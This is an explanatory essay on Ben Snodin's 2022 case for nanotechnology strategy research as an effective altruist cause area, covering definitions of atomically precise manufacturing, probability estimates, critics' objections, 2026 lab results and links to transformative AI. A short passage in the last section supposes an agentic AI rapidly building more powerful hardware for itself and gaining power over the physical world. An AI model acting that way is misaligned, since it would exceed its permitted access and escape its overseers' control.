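# Ben Snodin's case for nanotechnology strategy research as an effective altruist cause area

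## What did Snodin propose, and what technology did he mean?

On 2 May 2022 Ben Snodin, then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, published *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that a few people should take up nanotechnology strategy research, which is work on how to make the development of advanced nanotechnology go well for the world, rather than how to build it. Advanced nanotechnology here means a possible future form of manufacturing in which machines roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre across would join small molecules into finished products.

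Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and working time do the most good. A "cause area" is their term for a field of problems that someone might work on. Snodin wrote for the part of the movement that accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential.

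His case has four premises:

- Advanced nanotechnology could have dramatic effects, and these could raise or lower existential risk.
- There is a low but non-negligible chance that it arrives within 20 years, which he put at 1–2% even if transformative AI does not come first.
- Very little high-quality work exists on how to make its arrival go well.
- It seems possible to make progress on that question.

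Transformative AI (TAI) here means AI that brings a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The premises about existing work and possible progress are effective altruism's usual tests of neglectedness and tractability. The case needs all four premises to hold. Only very large effects can make up for such a low probability, so the case depends heavily on what Snodin counted as advanced nanotechnology.

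Snodin already had a doctorate in DNA nanotechnology from Oxford when he took up the subject. The University of Oxford's *Professor Ard Louis* page lists him among the students of a team that modelled DNA. He began the strategy work at the university's Future of Humanity Institute and had spent roughly nine months of full-time effort on it by the time he joined Rethink Priorities in early 2022. The Forum now lists his posts under the name Benedict Bruckamp.

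### Core, complex and consequential APM

The idea behind the proposal, now called atomically precise manufacturing (APM), comes from Eric Drexler, who set it out in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and added the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a short investigation by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), describes Drexler's picture of the mature technology. A "nanofactory", perhaps the size of a desktop machine, would take in molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of tiny devices with motors and gearboxes would bind these molecules and guide them into place, following a data file as a 3D printer does. The machinery would control where and in what order the molecules bond, whereas in ordinary solution chemistry they meet by drifting about.

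This has little to do with most of what is now called nanotechnology. That field covers almost anything between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, such as carbon nanotubes or folded DNA, and none of it is programmable manufacturing of large objects.

Snodin thought that people used the term APM too loosely, and he split it into three grades.

- **Core APM** is a system of nanoscale machines, each with exactly the intended atomic structure, that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful products that are equally exact.
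- **Complex APM** is a highly intricate version with very stiff parts, which works in a vacuum and performs many operations per second. Its products feed into progressively larger assembly machines, up to the scale of metres. Here Snodin relaxed the definition a little: machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise, and assembly only mostly mechanical.
- **Consequential APM** is complex APM that can make a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product every three days or faster.

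Core APM is certainly possible, because living cells contain it. The ribosome, an atomically precise machine, joins amino acids into proteins that are also atomically precise. Snodin said explicitly that no natural example proves the other two grades possible. A ribosome is made of soft, flexible material and works in water, so it provides little evidence about whether stiff machinery would work in a vacuum. Snodin also separated complex from consequential APM, which writers on the subject often group together, because engineers might build the machinery and then find it too unreliable, or too expensive to maintain, for its products to be cheap.

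Snodin's proposal covers a broader category, which he called advanced nanotechnology. He defined it as any highly advanced technology that uses nanoscale machinery to image and control processes at that scale, and whose manufacturing power roughly matches or exceeds that of consequential APM. He widened the subject because a future technology might reach the same power by another route, for example with machines that are less stiff or rely less on mechanical positioning, and would raise much the same strategic problems. He guessed there was a roughly 80% chance that advanced nanotechnology, if it existed in 2040, would not look like complex APM.

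The wider definition specifies the technology mainly by what it can produce. This is a weakness, because it makes large effects likely almost by definition and leaves the engineering open. Snodin also did not use the definition entirely consistently. The summary at the top of his post still requires mechanical assembly of small molecules, and in an interview with the newsletter Future Matters later that month, he described the machines of advanced nanotechnology as very stiff, which his full definition does not require.

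### The thresholds, and the reasons for expecting speed and low cost

Snodin's thresholds for consequential APM are far below the performance Drexler expects. Snodin reports Drexler's figures as $1 per kilogram or less, and three hours or less for a machine to produce its own mass. Snodin allows a price a thousand times higher and a pace 24 times slower. The three-hour figure comes from *Nanosystems*, where Drexler lists the assembly of one-kilogram objects in under 10,000 seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes) and production systems that double their own capital stock in the same time. Snodin thought his lower bar was "more than sufficient" for an extremely impactful technology, and he wanted a definition that would cover more of the ways the next few decades might go. His price ceiling matches the top of an earlier range in Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*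 (2004), which estimated that a computer memory made by self-copying machinery might in principle cost $1 to $1,000 per kilogram.

Such speed is expected because stiff parts that move only a very short distance can repeat the movement very often, and a great many of them fit into a small space. If one assembly system fills a cube 1,000 nanometres on a side, a cubic centimetre holds a trillion of them. Researchers now move single atoms with atomic force microscopes, which are poorly matched to the task because the instrument weighs at least a tenth of a gram and the atom about 10⁻²³ grams.

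Each operation still adds almost nothing to the product, so Snodin expected machines to take minutes, hours or days to make their own mass, rather than a second. A rough calculation supports this. A solid diamond cube of the size just mentioned would contain about 180 billion atoms. At one atom per operation and a million operations per second, the lowest rate on Drexler's list, the system would need about two days to produce its own mass. That is within the three-day limit, though not by much, and it assumes an operating rate that Drexler derived from theory. Snodin also cited bacteria as evidence, since some double in number, and presumably in total mass, roughly every ten minutes.

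Low cost would follow from high throughput if the inputs and the machinery were cheap and the waste were easy to handle. Snodin gave reasons for expecting each of these:

- The inputs might need only to contain the right elements, and carbon, which is abundant, makes excellent structural material.
- The machinery might copy itself. Chris Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, told Open Philanthropy (2014) that a factory able to copy itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month. At Snodin's slower pace of three days per copy, the same growth would take three months.
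- Machinery able to assemble products so efficiently could presumably also break waste down into something harmless.

He added a quick comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which suggests that evolved systems take between a hundred and ten thousand times less energy to manufacture than artificial ones.

Snodin offered these points as intuitions and said that they fell short of proof. The points about inputs and waste are the weakest, because he infers cheap refining and disposal from an ability to build nearly anything efficiently, and that ability is itself in doubt. The biological comparisons show that nanoscale machinery can make more cells and proteins quickly and cheaply, but they don't show that it could make laptops as quickly and cheaply.

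### A test of the price threshold

Snodin listed cheap solar power among the possible benefits, though he was unsure how large this benefit would be, since land and labour would cost as much as before. A reader of the post estimated the cost of a solar cell, assuming that it is 400 micrometres thick, has a density of 2.3 kilograms per litre, and turns 20% of sunlight into electricity. One square metre of it would have a mass of 0.92 kilograms and, at $1,000 per kilogram, would cost $920. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so the cell would produce 200 watts. That is $4.60 per watt, which the reader rounded to about $5, and is significantly more than existing cells cost.

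The assumed thickness is too high, as the reader partly acknowledged by noting that some cells have much thinner active layers. MIT has described research on 40-micrometre silicon cells that would need a quarter of the usual silicon, which implies that the usual wafer is about 160 micrometres thick. The same calculation then gives $1.84 per watt for an ordinary wafer and $0.46 for the thin one. The improvement comes entirely from getting more power out of each gram, at the same price per gram.

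At Snodin's threshold of a dollar per gram, any large effects would have to come from better performance, because the price is too high for most things that people buy by weight. A car of 1,500 kilograms would cost $1.5 million. The reader made the same point about batteries, which already cost less than $1,000 per kilogram, so the open question is how much better the new ones would be. At Drexler's $1 per kilogram, by contrast, even the thick solar cell would cost less than half a cent per watt. The reader still doubted that this alone would transform the economy, since manufacturing is a fairly small part of it. Equipment that could copy itself using only minerals from the ground and energy from the sun would be different, because anyone with a plot of land could then produce a large house and several cars.

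Snodin's lower bar is enough for products that are valuable in amounts of a few grams, such as processors or medical devices, but not for houses and cars. This does not weaken his argument much, because the effects he ranked highest come from weapons and computers.

### Effects on existential risk

In the Future Matters interview, Snodin said he mostly thinks of advanced nanotechnology as a "very powerful, very general manufacturing technology", and his account of its dangers follows from that. He borrowed categories for two of these dangers from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which classifies the ways a technology could leave civilisation open to devastation.

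One danger is that, if manufacturing devices were widespread and unrestricted, individuals or small groups might produce highly destructive weapons that only states can make today. Snodin called this plausible if society failed to regulate the technology. Open Philanthropy had reached a similar view in 2015, reasoning that nanofactories could make more nanofactories from common materials and that new designs would move quickly from prototype to product. Drexler answered that manufacturers could build nanofactories that make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This would help only as long as nobody built an unrestricted nanofactory.

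States might also acquire weapons more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than their current nuclear and biological weapons. Snodin argued that some governments might see enough strategic advantage in such weapons to want them, and he pointed to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which pursued agents that could have harmed the Soviet population too. He granted that a weapon able to kill everyone would appeal less than one that kills only some people, and that Soviet leaders may have believed they could isolate themselves.

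The same manufacturing power might instead reduce the danger. States might give up their present arsenals if it gave them weapons that were more useful and less likely to cause a global catastrophe. Snodin called this "very plausible", as he did the more dangerous weapons, and did not argue that either was more likely. Even in the favourable case, the transition would be risky, whatever the final weapons were like. Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy that the technology could set off an arms race, or that one country might use force to stop another from getting it first.

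Snodin's list of main effects also includes faster computers, which could bring TAI forward. Among the effects he thought perhaps less important, surveillance could, like weapons, do both harm and good. Swarms of cheap, insect-sized drones could let a state watch and control its whole population. That might make bad values permanent, but it might also stop private citizens from building weapons of mass destruction. Local production of food and medicine, without supply chains, could help people survive other catastrophes.

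### Grey goo

Grey goo, the best-known fear about nanotechnology, plays a small part in the proposal. The term refers to self-replicating machines that run out of control and turn the living world into copies of themselves. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, an early attempt to analyse the danger quantitatively, uses the term "global ecophagy" instead. Snodin grouped the scenario with state weapons and noted that it is the only one of his main effects that requires the products themselves to be novel nanoscale devices.

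A reader of the post doubted the grey goo scenario on several grounds. Organisms are already self-replicating systems of nanoscale machinery, and none of the millions of kinds has come close to taking over the world. This may be because a species that does well in one environment tends to do badly in others, and a population that explodes feeds its predators. Organisms that eat other organisms run out of food if they multiply too fast, while those that live on sunlight cannot move quickly. The reader also expected advanced manufacturing to provide defences, such as ways to detect dangerous replicators early and build countermeasures. Grey goo used as a weapon would probably destroy whoever released it, so a threat to use it would be hard to believe unless it came from a state that had prepared its own protection and faced a rival unable to retaliate.

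The strategic reasons seem stronger than the ecological ones. Evolution works by small local improvements, and the reader conceded that designers don't have to. The case for APM depends on designed machines being able to do things that evolved ones cannot, so anyone who accepts it has little reason to treat the limits of bacteria as limits on all replicators.

Snodin told Future Matters that grey goo would be among the last things anyone could make with the technology. An autonomous, self-sufficient replicator seemed to him far harder to build than a better computer, hard to produce by accident, and of little use to anyone. He kept grey goo in the post because it seemed possible and because "there are crazy people". Drexler went further in a comment on a journal article, calling the scenarios "popular fantasies" that grew out of statements in his first book, and saying that even those statements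 had become obsolete within a few years. According to Open Philanthropy, neither Drexler nor Phoenix thought runaway replicators were physically impossible, and Phoenix expected that someone would eventually try to make them. Both thought other risks from APM were more likely and would arrive sooner.

### How large, and in which direction

Snodin guessed that if advanced nanotechnology arrived within 20 years and before TAI, there would be about a 70% chance of effects at least as important as those on his main list. "It's hard for me to imagine this not being a really big deal", he wrote, adding that he had not thought about it much and that his imagination might be at fault. Because the estimate assumes a technology that already meets his thresholds, the remaining 30% has to cover cases in which such manufacturing exists but matters less than expected. The solar-cell calculation suggests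 one such case, in which products meet the price threshold but are not much better than what they replace.

The 70% figure covers both good and bad effects. Snodin was very unsure which would outweigh the other, and even whether he would rather learn that the technology was coming sooner or later than expected. That uncertainty would be a serious problem for someone deciding whether to build it. It weakens the case for strategy research less, because such research aims to change the outcome, but it does mean that researchers could not simply try to speed the technology up or slow it down. Snodin leaned towards not speeding it up, since progress is easier to speed up than to slow down and waiting keeps the choice open. When Future Matters asked him how to weigh the good effects against the bad, he considered an arrival in 2025 and guessed that it would be bad overall, "but it's very unclear".

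## How likely did he think it was by 2040, and do the estimates hold up?

These effects matter only if the technology is possible, and matter to the proposal mainly if it could arrive soon. Snodin estimated the probability of each separately. He called the technology "feasible" if a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build it, whatever the cost. He warned that his probabilities came from fairly shallow thinking and were very unstable.

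### Could anyone ever build it?

Snodin gave complex APM, the stiff, fast, scaled-up machinery, a 50% chance of being feasible. He knew of no convincing argument that it was impossible, but he would not have been very surprised to learn that it was. Atoms come in a limited number of kinds and sizes, and perhaps no arrangement of them would produce the parts designers need.

If complex APM is feasible, he thought there was a 10–50% chance that consequential APM is too, which makes 5–25% overall. He worried that tiny machines might be unreliable and expensive to run, and that there might be no design that turns their theoretical advantages into practical ones.

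For advanced nanotechnology, the widest category, Snodin's estimate rises again, to 20–70%. It has to be at least as high as his estimate for consequential APM, which the category includes. He roughly tripled that estimate because the wider category covers many more possible technologies, and said that this "feels reasonable". This is the weakest step in his estimate. The midpoint of the range rises from 15% to 45%, so two-thirds of the final probability comes from technologies that he could describe only as departures from APM.

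The pattern of falling and then rising odds resembles the views of Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler whom Snodin took seriously. As Snodin understood him, Jones thinks something like complex APM is feasible but doubts that it would have the capabilities Drexler expects. In the Soft Machines blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Jones suggested that softer, more biological kinds of nanotechnology may have a greater impact in some areas, and much sooner.

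The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley made a more basic objection in 2001. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), he argued that a reaction site has no room for all the atoms needed to control a reaction ("fat fingers"), and that atoms would stay stuck to the tool ("sticky fingers"). Drexler answered that about three atoms would be enough and that experimenters had already placed single atoms.

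### The dates

Snodin put the median arrival date at about 2110, assuming the technology is feasible. He gave no median without that assumption, because if the technology has less than a 50% chance of being feasible, there is no date by which it will more likely than not exist.

He guessed a 4–5% chance of arrival by 2040, made up of 1–2% for arrival without TAI coming first and 3% for arrival after TAI. These estimates don't assume that the technology is feasible. They fit the 2110 median reasonably well. If the chance of success were the same every year, that median would imply about a 13% chance by 2040 if the technology is feasible, and half that at even odds of feasibility. His total is somewhat lower, as one would expect for a technology that needs decades of groundwork.

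*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* describes the 1–2% estimate in two inconsistent ways. In one place it is the probability of arrival by 2040 "assuming that advanced nanotechnology comes before TAI", which is a conditional probability. Elsewhere it is the probability that the technology arrives by 2040 "and isn't preceded by TAI", which is a joint probability. The difference can be large. If there were a 20% chance that nanotechnology would come before TAI at any date, a conditional 1–2% would amount to a joint probability of only 0.2–0.4%. Snodin presumably meant the joint probability, because he added the figure to his 3%, which makes sense only on that reading.

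Snodin cited two other people's guesses. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson reported an estimate of roughly 100 to 300 years for something similar, and Snodin's median is at the early end of that range. Daniel Eth, a former colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, guessed 1% for nearly the same event to which Snodin gave 1–2%, and expected his number to change by no more than a factor of ten. Snodin called Eth's guess "somewhat independent", but Eth also commented on drafts of the post, so his guess only weakly supports Snodin's estimate.

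Manifold's *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, a play-money prediction market that uses Snodin's term, stood much higher, at 41%. It seems to have had only about a dozen traders, and it also counts arrival after TAI. Still, 41% is hard to reconcile with an even chance that complex APM is possible at all.

### The pace so far

The main evidence against an early date was slow progress. Snodin guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. At that rate, the remaining 90% would take another 315 years, until about 2337. For APM to arrive by 2110, his median estimate, progress would have to average more than three and a half times its past speed. Arrival by 2040 would require about 17 times that speed. Nobody can measure "10% of the way" precisely, but a different guess of similar size would still imply that Snodin was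 forecasting a marked acceleration.

His reasons for expecting one were that few people had tried, that a field or a well-funded private project might emerge, and that AI was already improving the modelling of molecules. He guessed that $10–100 million a year went to work fairly well targeted at advanced nanotechnology, most of it at the company Zyvex and in a project at Canadian Bank Note. Companies and academics had little reason to join in because the early steps promised few commercial products.

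Both projects follow the "hard path", on which researchers use scanning probe microscopes to move atoms directly. IBM first demonstrated this in 1989, and Snodin thought the technique had not improved much since. The "soft path", which Drexler favours, uses engineered proteins or similar molecules as building material, outside their usual role in living cells. Snodin counted David Baker's protein engineering, Christian Schafmeister's rigid synthetic molecules called spiroligomers, and some work on DNA structures as relevant, though less well targeted. Nobody had yet used a protein structure to position molecules for assembly, which is perhaps the first step on this path.

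Snodin thought the soft path was more promising, but admitted that he had mostly absorbed this view from people around him, who may have got it from Drexler. He also said that unexpectedly fast progress on the hard path was perhaps the most likely way the technology could turn out to be much easier than it looked.

### A chance below one in 10,000

One commenter on *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, possibly the Forum user Muireall, found even 1–2% "astonishingly high". The commenter put the chance below one in 10,000 and called that figure very conservative.

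The critic saw no active research programme that would lead to advanced nanotechnology by 2040. Without something like the Apollo programme, a small number of researchers would need several breakthroughs, each depending on the one before. They would have to develop new methods of synthesis, new molecules, ways to assemble them, and systems to supply power and information, in about the time it takes to train three generations of graduate students. Simulation was too slow and inaccurate to save much time by letting teams work on later stages in parallel. No profit motive or arms race was pushing anyone to fund a larger effort, and the critic thought even a very large project had only a slim chance of success.

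Nobody had shown APM to be infeasible, and Snodin had counted this in its favour. The critic replied that scientists conclude it is infeasible more often than one might think, but have no reason to publish. The critic argued that a rebuttal would be of little scientific interest and would not help their research or careers, and that Smalley's debate with Drexler had not helped his reputation.

Snodin agreed that the world was not on track and that the incentives were poor, though he still thought the lack of strong rebuttals was some evidence. He mainly replied that 99.99% confidence is very hard to justify, because in the most extreme outcomes some assumption that seemed solid usually turns out to be false. He had in mind a scenario where AI that is powerful, but not enough to count as TAI, greatly speeds up the relevant research. He also saw a very small further chance that the technology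 is much easier than it looks, since perhaps nobody had really tried.

The critic answered that forecasters who are reluctant to be confident may give roughly the same probability to increasingly specific scenarios, although each added condition should lower it. This is a fair objection to Snodin's first reply, because his scenario requires AI that is strong enough to transform laboratory science but not the economy, a feasible technology, and enough time to build it. The critic also said that some people had tried, and expected little from machine learning because the structures are so unlike those in existing data.

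The critic then listed places where *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book, might fail:

- Friction in some of the best real candidates for bearings, nested carbon nanotubes, seemed to be orders of magnitude worse than Drexler's figures.
- A theoretical limit on how little energy a vibrating solid can lose might rule out his more efficient designs. Energy loss and cooling were already weak points in the book.
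- Drexler mostly analysed parts in isolation. A very stiff arm is of little use if the object it is working on wobbles, and the surfaces where parts touch would lose further energy as vibration.
- The most accurate simulations had errors of a few percent even on easy properties and could hardly follow motion beyond trillionths of a second, which may be too crude for designing reliable mechanisms.

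The critic linked to an expanded version of these arguments in January 2023.

The evidence on friction is less clear than the critic's summary suggests. Cook, Buehler and Spakovszky (2013) noted that published estimates for nanotube bearings differed by up to eight orders of magnitude. With so wide a range, simulations could neither refute nor support Drexler's figures. In *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017) later offered a way to estimate drag from the random fluctuations in short simulations, which makes such comparisons easier. Nobody can settle the question for a complete machine until someone builds at least some of its moving parts.

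The two sides were also partly discussing different technologies. The critic would not have been surprised if machines could beat living cells by a factor of a hundred or so at making the kinds of things cells make, and gave something closer to that a 1% chance by 2040. The critic thought it very unlikely that machines could also make a wide range of other products, and do so faster or with less energy. Snodin's definition requires manufacturing power on the scale of consequential APM, so the weaker technology would not qualify.

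### A billion dollars and an Apollo-quality organisation

Another reader, apparently Peter McCluskey, who had been involved in a relevant startup about 20 years earlier, guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology could probably arrive in under ten years, given about a billion dollars and an organisation at least as competent as the Apollo programme. He did not expect this to happen, because the first usable assembler would help its buyers build better ones, so the company that paid for the research could not expect to keep the market. A new cold war might change the incentives, which he called a "medium-sized reason for concern".

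The estimate depends more on the quality of the organisation than on the billion dollars, which existing projects would spend in ten years if their funding is at the top of Snodin's range. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a post that also appears to be McCluskey's, argues that the United States was able to run such projects only from about 1940 to 1969. It suggests perhaps 10 to 20 years on a typical budget.

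A commenter on that post who had done a doctorate with scanning tunnelling microscopes doubted that organisation was the obstacle. Even in an excellent vacuum, highly reactive surfaces collect stray molecules. A tool that picks up atoms will sometimes pick up a cluster instead, and a ratchet meant to release atoms one at a time will sometimes run backwards. Another commenter replied that a ratchet would practically never run backwards if each step used 20 times the typical thermal energy.

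That works out at about two slips in a billion steps, or one every eight minutes at Drexler's minimum rate of a million operations per second. Using forty times the thermal energy would cut this to one in thousands of years but double the waste heat. Engineers could apparently solve this problem by using more energy, but the critic thought *Nanosystems* was weakest on energy.

### Carbon atoms in place, 2026

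Four years after Snodin's post, the Canadian Bank Note project he had named produced a substantial result on the hard path. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported building small carbon structures by mechanically placing two carbon atoms at a time. They work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, with funding from the Canadian government and the parent company.

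A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface. The CBN team reversed this by moving a silicon chip with a flat end, the build site, over tall molecules standing on a silicon surface. Each molecule serves as a probe for imaging the site and as a tool that carries the next part, a pair of carbon atoms attached to a germanium atom and capped with iodine.

The team first used voltage pulses to strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen-coated surface, leaving two reactive spots. They removed the iodine cap, lined up the molecule with the spots and switched off the voltage. They then brought the molecule and the surface together repeatedly, 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time, and took an image after each approach. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, pulling back broke its link to the germanium, and the pair stayed on the chip. The mechanical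 movement supplied the energy for the reaction. The whole procedure took place at 4 kelvin (−269°C).

The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The team also added second pairs on top of existing ones to make four-carbon chains, a structure nobody had reported before. Across four kinds of step, 327 of 351 attempts (93%) gave the intended result. Success rates ranged from 97% for placing a second pair beside the first to 84% for the most crowded step.

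A companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on preparing the surface and designing the tool. On bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers could aim for a particular structure over only about five steps. To remove silicon, they replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, though 163 successes without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

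These experiments largely remove Smalley's sticky fingers as an objection in principle. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) explains that the carbon starts as part of the tool, so the tool never has to pick up a loose atom and let it go. It quotes Damian Allis, a co-author of both preprints, suggesting that the controversy over feasibility "may have found its end". He is right about the basic reaction. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who tried to test Drexler's ideas, had complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that nobody had even pulled a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. The CBN team worked on silicon rather than diamond, but has now formed carbon–carbon bonds at chosen places.

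One detail supports the critic's doubts about simulation. Calculations on small stand-in molecules gave a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium–carbon bond on the tool and 5.139 for the silicon–carbon bond on the chip, a difference of about 1%. If anything, this suggested that the carbon would stay on the tool, but in the laboratory it nearly always went to the chip. The simple comparison would have misled a designer, although a fuller simulation did reproduce the transfer.

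### How far this is from manufacturing

The error rate is one measure of how far the technology has to go. At a 93% success rate per step, a sequence of nine placements would succeed without correction a little over half the time, and a sequence of 100 about once in a thousand tries. Rintamaki says the assembler design in *Nanosystems* has four million atoms. To have an even chance of placing them all without a mistake, two at a time, a machine could fail only about once in three million steps, compared with one in 15 now. Manufacturers could correct some errors and tolerate others, and Blue and colleagues made a first attempt at correction by removing stray silicon atoms, but the gap is still very large.

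Speed and scale are further off. Drexler's machines would perform at least a million operations per second, whereas the CBN team stops to take images during each operation and moves to a new molecule for the next one. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and the largest pattern so far has 18. The assembling machine is still a laboratory microscope, and the process has made none of its parts.

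Rintamaki divides the hard path into five milestones: mechanically driven synthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure made that way, electric motors, assemblers, and a first object large enough to see. Rintamaki thought earlier experiments with single atoms had already reached the first. The four-carbon chains are a first step toward the second, and there has been no progress on the other three.

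These milestones also show where Snodin and the critic disagree. If each of the last four had about a 32% chance of being reached in time, given that the one before it was reached, the chance of reaching them all by 2040 would be about 1%. At 10% each, it would be one in 10,000. So a threefold disagreement about each step can produce a hundredfold disagreement about the outcome. The calculation leaves out the soft path and any other route, which would raise the total somewhat.

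The CBN results are a reason to raise the odds that complex APM is feasible, but a much weaker reason to raise the 2040 estimate. It took 34 years after *Nanosystems* to build a carbon structure of 18 atoms, and only about 13 years remain to develop motors, assemblers and everything after them. One-in-three odds at every stage look generous at anything like that pace. Snodin's 1–2% is therefore hard to defend unless AI that falls short of TAI speeds up research, which he was already counting on.

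## How does transformative AI change the case?

About two-thirds of Snodin's 4–5% estimate for nanotechnology comes from futures in which transformative AI (TAI) arrives first. In 2022 he gave TAI a 16% chance of arriving by 2040, which now looks low. Raising that figure also raises the estimate for nanotechnology, but it undermines his main argument for working on the subject, because he doubted that anyone could usefully plan for a world after TAI.

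### How each technology could speed up the other

Nanotechnology could bring transformative AI (TAI) sooner by making computers cheaper and more powerful. Snodin called this very plausible and guessed, very tentatively, that nanotechnology would affect TAI before it affected weapons. He also speculated that developers with so much computing power might keep using their existing training methods, which could affect how safe the resulting AI is. Nanoscale instruments might also record a brain in enough detail for engineers to copy it in software or model AI on it. These effects all require nanotechnology to arrive before TAI, so they matter less if TAI is close.

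AI that falls short of TAI could speed up nanotechnology, mainly by designing molecules. Snodin's 1–2% estimate rests mainly on this possibility, which requires AI to transform laboratory science before it transforms the economy. That order seems less strange now than it did in 2022. Damon Binder noted in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI systems had begun to prove long-open mathematical results and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. AI has not yet caused anything like a second industrial revolution. But mathematics and software don't require a laboratory, so these successes are weak evidence about chemistry.

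Transformative AI could rapidly develop nanotechnology and then use it. Snodin worried that an AI acting as an agent could quickly build more powerful hardware for itself and gain the ability to transform the physical world. In that case, the outcome would depend mostly on the AI's goals and on who controlled the AI.

The influences could also reinforce each other. The Foresight Institute, which promotes the technology, has described a loop in which nanofactories make computers thousands of times cheaper and more powerful, and these computers run engineering software that designs new nanofactory products thousands of times faster than human teams could.

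### Protein design and the soft path

In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) argued that AI had removed a long-standing obstacle on the soft path. In 1981 he had proposed that the ability to design proteins would lead to molecular machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. Protein design proved possible but very difficult. By his account, progress was disappointing for 40 years, until the arrival of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and generative models that propose entirely new proteins.

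Later results support him on design. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how one such model, RFdiffusion, generates new structures to meet a specified shape or function. It also reports that Anthropic's model Claude autonomously designed new binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, and that experiments validated them. Some researchers now link AI design to automated construction and testing, and feed the results back into the model.

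Most of this effort has other aims. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) lists vaccines, antibodies, drugs, enzymes and basic science among the likely benefits, but not nanoscale machinery. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026) cites many recent papers on binders and antibodies. It also cites work on motif scaffolding, a problem closer to Drexler's purpose. In motif scaffolding, a designer specifies a small functional fragment and the model finds a protein that holds it in the right arrangement.

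A binder only has to hold its target, while an assembler has to bring reactive molecules together to within about 0.1 nanometres (Drexler's figure), release the product and repeat the operation. The clearest recent advance in placing atoms, by Cowie and colleagues, used microscopes and so belongs to the hard path.

Drexler himself called the remaining chain of developments long, running from systems of proteins through several further generations of materials and devices. He expected design to be the bottleneck again, and AI to determine how fast it went. That may be too hopeful about the later generations, because AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of protein structures that experimenters had built up over decades, and nobody has a comparable collection for stiff machines that work in a vacuum. Snodin's critic gave much the same reason for expecting little from machine learning.

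### The 3%, and the same sum today

Snodin estimated the chance of nanotechnology arriving after TAI, but by 2040, by multiplying three guesses:

- a 16% chance of TAI by 2040
- a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible
- a 40% chance that someone builds it between TAI and 2040, if it is feasible and TAI arrives in time

The product is 3.2%, which he rounded to 3%. Adding the 1–2% gives his total of 4–5%. The product is sensitive to his feasibility guess. The ends of his range, 20% and 70%, would give 1.3% and 4.5%.

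He invited readers to substitute their own probabilities for TAI. Recent forecasts imply a probability well above 16%, though none uses his definition of TAI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and gives it an 80–90% chance within a decade, according to a podcast summary by Luisa Rodriguez. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, giving a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026.

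Patel and Kokotajlo forecast what AI will be able to do, whereas TAI is defined by its effects on society. AI could match every expert by 2030 and still take years to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Full automation would surely count as TAI, so Erdil's median implies at least about an even chance of TAI by 2040.

If the other numbers stay the same, Snodin's product becomes 10% with a 50% chance of TAI and 16% with an 80% chance. These are illustrations rather than new estimates, and they are incomplete because the other numbers should change too.

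The 40% chance should rise if TAI comes earlier, since more time would remain before 2040. If Snodin had in mind an average of five years between TAI and 2040, a 40% chance is equivalent to about 10% a year. At that rate, a ten-year gap would give 64%.

The 1–2% estimate should shrink because it covers only futures in which nanotechnology arrives before transformative AI (TAI), and earlier TAI leaves less time for that. One simple adjustment is to scale the estimate in proportion to the chance that TAI has not arrived by 2040, which was 84% on Snodin's figures.

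| Chance of TAI by 2040 | Nanotechnology after TAI, using 40% | Nanotechnology after TAI, using 64% | Nanotechnology before TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (Snodin) | 3% | 5% | 1–2% |
| 50% (illustration) | 10% | 16% | 0.6–1.2% |
| 80% (illustration) | 16% | 26% | 0.2–0.5% |

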